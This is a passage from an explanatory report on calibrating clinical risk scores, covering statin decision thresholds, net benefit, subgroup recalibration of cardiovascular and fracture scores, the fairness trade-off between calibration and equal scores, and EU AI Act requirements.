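In 2013, two American cardiology bodies set a threshold of this kind when they recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds 7.5%. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) explain in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that this threshold implies that the benefit of a statin to someone who would otherwise fall ill is about 12 times its burden on someone who would not. They also cite evidence that the accompanying risk calculator substantially overestimates risk, so doctors who follow it will treat too many people.

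Mishra and colleagues prove that calibration matters most at the threshold. If a higher score means a higher event rate, then among all recalibrations that keep patients in the same order, net benefit is highest if and only if the score is calibrated at the threshold. Errors elsewhere don't reduce net benefit unless they move a patient across the threshold.

They therefore propose a recalibration method that gives more weight to patients whose risk is near the threshold. For statins, the important range might be 5% to 10%, because doctors' decisions vary within it. This weighting makes the fit less precise, because patients outside that range contribute less to it. Famiglini, Campagner and Cabitza (2023), in *Towards a Rigorous Calibration Assessment Framework*, likewise argue that poor calibration does most harm near the threshold, and that a summary over all stated probabilities can hide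 opposite errors in different ranges.

Both approaches examine ranges of the stated probability, so neither would reveal a problem with method A or raise its net benefit above 0.25 at a threshold of 0.6. To make the best decisions for both carriers and non-carriers, the doctor needs a score that puts each group on the correct side of the threshold.

### The advice in the QUMPHY guide

The July 2026 practice guide by Harris and colleagues also starts from a decision. A clinician prescribes a drug when a measured quantity exceeds a limit. If the device gives only a single predicted value, and it is above the limit, the clinician can tell that the probability of exceeding the limit is more than 0.5, but not whether it is closer to 0.5 or to 1. An interval that straddles the limit is more useful, because the clinician then knows to repeat the measurement or use a more accurate device. A full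 probability distribution is better still, because the clinician can use it to calculate the risk of prescribing the drug needlessly.

All of this depends on the uncertainty being right for the individual patient. Suppose the limit is 140 mmHg, the predicted blood pressure is 150 and the stated standard deviation is 5. With Gaussian errors, the probability that the true pressure exceeds the limit is 0.98. If the standard deviation for patients with distorted signals is actually 10, the probability for such a patient is 0.84. A clinician who requires 95% certainty would treat in the first case and measure again in the second. For a predicted pressure of 170, both probabilities exceed 0.99, so the wrong standard deviation would not change the decision.

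Harris and colleagues conclude that when a diagnosis rests on one prediction, the reliability of that prediction matters, not the average over a test set. Bench and colleagues likewise value reliability at small scales because clinicians often have only one or a few measurements per patient.

Nobody can measure the reliability of a single prediction. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that robust measures are lacking and call for new ones, but any new measure would still have to pool patients assumed to be similar.

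They advise developers to calculate "adaptive" and "local" reliability measures for a range of model settings, then choose the method and settings with the best trade-off between reliability and predictive performance. They also recommend inspecting reliability diagrams for trends in overconfidence or underconfidence.

How well this works depends on what "local" and "adaptive" mean. In the guide, a local measure usually groups cases by their stated uncertainty, as ECE does, and Method A would score perfectly on it. An adaptive measure groups cases by something else. Of the guide's two examples, grouping blood-pressure readings by signal quality is sound, but grouping diagnoses by true class can favour exaggerated probabilities.

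The guide also does not specify how much predictive performance a developer should give up for better calibration. In Bench and colleagues' comparison, the blood-pressure method with the lowest calibration error by one measure was less accurate than another method. A developer cannot tell which would serve patients better without knowing what decision the predictions will inform. Net benefit puts accuracy and calibration on one scale, because inaccurate and miscalibrated predictions both lead to wrong treatments.

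### Recalibrating heart and fracture risks by subgroup

Doctors already use risk scores that are calibrated overall but not within subgroups. Barda and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, studied two of them in Israeli health records. The Pooled Cohort Equations, the formulas behind the statin calculator, predict cardiovascular disease. FRAX predicts fractures caused by weak bones. The study covered 1,021,041 patients for the first score and 1,116,324 for the second.

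Barda and colleagues defined subgroups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. They then adapted the multicalibration algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues to correct the predictions. Their main measure was calibration-in-the-large, a ratio between observed and predicted risk whose ideal value is 1. An earlier version of the study, *Addressing Fairness in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration* (2019), reports how much this ratio varied across hundreds of subgroups:

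| Risk score | Ratio, all patients | Middle 60% of subgroups, before | Middle 60% of subgroups, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.49 | 0.97 to 1.07 |
| Fractures | 0.99 | 0.87 to 1.25 | 0.95 to 1.03 |

Judged by the overall ratios alone, the scores needed almost no correction, but in a fifth of the subgroups the ratio for cardiovascular disease was above 1.49. In the journal version, the correction reduced the variance of the ratio across subgroups by 98.8% for cardiovascular disease and 94.3% for fractures. It also very slightly improved the scores' ability to rank patients by risk.

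Errors of this size can change treatment. If a subgroup's risks are overstated by 49%, a patient with a stated risk of 9% has a true risk of about 6%, below the 7.5% threshold for statins. Of 1,000 such patients, about 60 would fall ill without treatment and 940 would not. The 7.5% threshold implies that 12.3 needless treatments cancel the benefit of one needed treatment, so treating all 1,000 would cancel the benefit of about 76 needed treatments while providing only 60. A patient in the same subgroup with a stated risk of 20% has a true risk of about 13%, so the recommendation stays the same.

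Chance cannot explain how much the ratio varied across subgroups before correction. The smallest subgroup had 5,000 people (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026, *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*). If 5% of them had an event, chance would typically shift the ratio by about 6%, far less than the differences before correction. However, chance could explain much of the variation that remained after correction.

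Tseng and colleagues also note that Barda and colleagues tested the correction on patients whose data the algorithm had not used, but not at an independent institution. These patients came from the same health organisation as those whose data it had used, so the result does not show that the correction would work elsewhere.

Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, corrected models on one population and tested them on another. They used multiaccuracy, a weaker condition than multicalibration, which requires the average prediction to be right in each group but not at each level of stated risk. One experiment simulated a change of place and time, and the other a change caused by migration. On the new populations, the correction reduced the average error in calibration-in-the-large by 71.8% and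 its variance by 70.7%. This is better than the result for new blood-pressure patients, where recalibration on 45 people often made the intervals worse. The larger datasets may explain some of the difference, but the corrections also had different aims.

The same kind of algorithm can help when no individual records exist. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* describes how developers adjusted a baseline predictor until it matched the published death rates for each age and sex group. They had planned to do the same for people with particular illnesses but doubted the quality of the published figures, which limits how accurate the correction can be.

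Developers can also account for relevant group differences when they first build a model. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* reports that the calibration of earlier British heart-risk tools varied across White European, South Asian and Black British patients. The developers of the later QRISK3 and QR4 tools included ethnicity and deprivation as predictors and checked calibration by subgroup.

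None of these results shows that patients became healthier. Tseng and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of bias correction, and none met their standard for evidence from clinical use, which requires a test in an actual clinical workflow. The subgroup results are also averages, so a subgroup can have a perfect ratio overall while its stated risks are wrong near 7.5%, where the statin decision is made.

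### Why calibration and equal scores conflict

Calibration within groups is not the only thing people mean by fair treatment. Someone who is ill may also object if ill people in their group get lower risk scores than ill people in another group, since a lower score can mean no treatment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, formalise these ideas as three conditions:

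- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the condition get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the condition get the same average score in each group.

They prove that all three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or if prediction is perfect. A short calculation shows why. Let μ be a group's base rate, a the average score of its ill members and b the average score of its healthy members. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate:

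μ = μa + (1 − μ)b

Rearranging gives

b / (1 − a) = μ / (1 − μ)

If a and b are the same in both groups, the left side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction (a = 1 and b = 0), where the left side is undefined.

For example, suppose a calibrated model gives a score of 0.1 or 0.8 to each of 100 people in two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.1 | 60 | 90 |
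| People with a score of 0.8 | 40 | 10 |
| People who are ill | 38 | 17 |
| Average score of ill people | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Average score of healthy people | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ill people below a threshold of 0.6 | 16% | 53% |

A score of 0.8 means the same thing in both groups, but a doctor who uses it misses more than half of the ill people in group 2. The developers could equalise the average scores of ill people by raising group 2's lower score from 0.1 to 0.59, but only 9 of the 90 people with that score are ill. The average score of healthy people in group 2 would then rise to 0.60, three times the figure for group 1.

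This conflict was behind a well-known dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of being arrested again. Critics found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both claims can be true because, as Kleinberg and colleagues observe, the critics were describing violations of the second and third conditions, while the defenders were pointing to the first.

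Kleinberg and colleagues prove that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. They don't recommend which condition to give up, but they call calibration within groups "clearly crucial" for a risk tool.

A subgroup correction like Barda and colleagues' therefore cannot settle every complaint about fairness. It makes a stated risk of 8% mean the same in every group, so one treatment threshold is equally justified for all of them, but illness can still be missed more often in some groups than in others. Distorting the scores to equalize those rates would put some people on the wrong side of the threshold. Better predictors can reduce both problems because they bring the model closer to perfect prediction.

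### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act can require information about groups but does not prescribe a scale of assessment. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the information supplied with a high-risk system must include its level of accuracy, the measures used and, "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the system is meant to be used. The law firm CMS summarises Article 10 as requiring training, validation and test data to have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups concerned.

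Neither requirement mentions calibration. A provider could report how many ill people a system misses in each group without showing whether its stated probabilities are right for that group. The words "when appropriate" also leave room for disagreement over which groups to report.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

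Technical standards could eventually make the requirements more precise, and a provider that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

The amendment may make it easier to use the data needed for subgroup checks. Testing a model by ethnicity or health status requires sensitive personal data, which European privacy law restricts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for certain processing of personal data to detect bias.

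### Three ways to choose a scale

One position is to check calibration in the groups that a decision affects. Futami and Ishida do this with a fixed list of interpretable groups, such as online comments that mention a particular gender, religion or race. They report the calibration error of the worst group and can exclude groups below a minimum size. This approach suits regulation because anyone can understand the list and object if a group is missing. But it cannot find errors in groups that nobody has named, such as patients whose movement distorts their recordings.

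Another position is to check calibration at the finest scale the data support. *Measuring multi-calibration* proposes a measure that gives noisier subgroups less weight, so an analyst can include many small ones without letting chance dominate the result. The paper suggests at least ten cases per subgroup, which is enough to calculate a result but far too few to rely on it. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to estimate a model's performance in small subgroups with less data.

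However, the amount of data is a poor guide to the amount of harm. At a threshold of 0.40, a very fine check would find large errors in method A that don't change anyone's treatment. But a small minority would get the coarsest check, or count least in the total, even if errors in their predictions led to many wrong decisions.

A third position is to stop ranking methods by calibration and use a proper score or the loss from decisions. The two are closely related. Suppose patients are treated when their stated probability of needing treatment is at least t, and that a needless treatment carries a loss of t and a missed one a loss of 1 − t. A patient who needs treatment and has a stated probability p misses it at every threshold above p, and integrating the loss over those thresholds gives (1 − p)² / 2. A patient who doesn't need treatment gets it at every threshold up to p, which gives p²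 / 2. Both are half the patient's Brier score.

The Brier score thus measures the average loss when every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally important. B has the better Brier score, even though A gives better decisions at thresholds between 0.45 and 0.50. If doctors use one threshold, net benefit at that threshold is more relevant than the Brier score. If they use several, or patients weigh the side effects differently, the analyst can calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds.

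Analysts can use decision loss without knowing which groups matter. They could discover that B is better at a threshold of 0.6, for example, without knowing who carries the gene variant. But this takes more data than checking calibration in a known group. About 400 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in net benefit between A and B, while about 35 known carriers are enough to detect A's calibration error in that group. The calibration check can't show whether the error matters, however.

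Net benefit also depends on information that may not exist. People have to agree on a threshold, and the choice of threshold can change which method is better, as it did in Hu's comparison of content moderators. Mishra and colleagues assume that the analyst knows what would have happened without treatment. Once doctors prescribe statins based on a score, some high-risk patients stay healthy because of the drug, and the score will seem to have overestimated their risk.

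Like ECE, an overall net benefit can hide harm to a minority. Suppose a new model raises net benefit by 0.02 for 90% of patients and lowers it by 0.10 for the other 10%. The overall change is 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.10 = +0.008, so the new model looks better. Calculating net benefit separately for each affected group would reveal the loss if the groups are large enough.

For a high-stakes decision with an agreed threshold, this combination is more informative than any single calibration measure. Checking calibration near the threshold within each group can then help developers find the cause of a loss. Without an agreed threshold, ranking methods by a proper score is safer, and checking calibration within the affected groups shows where the chosen method still needs correction.
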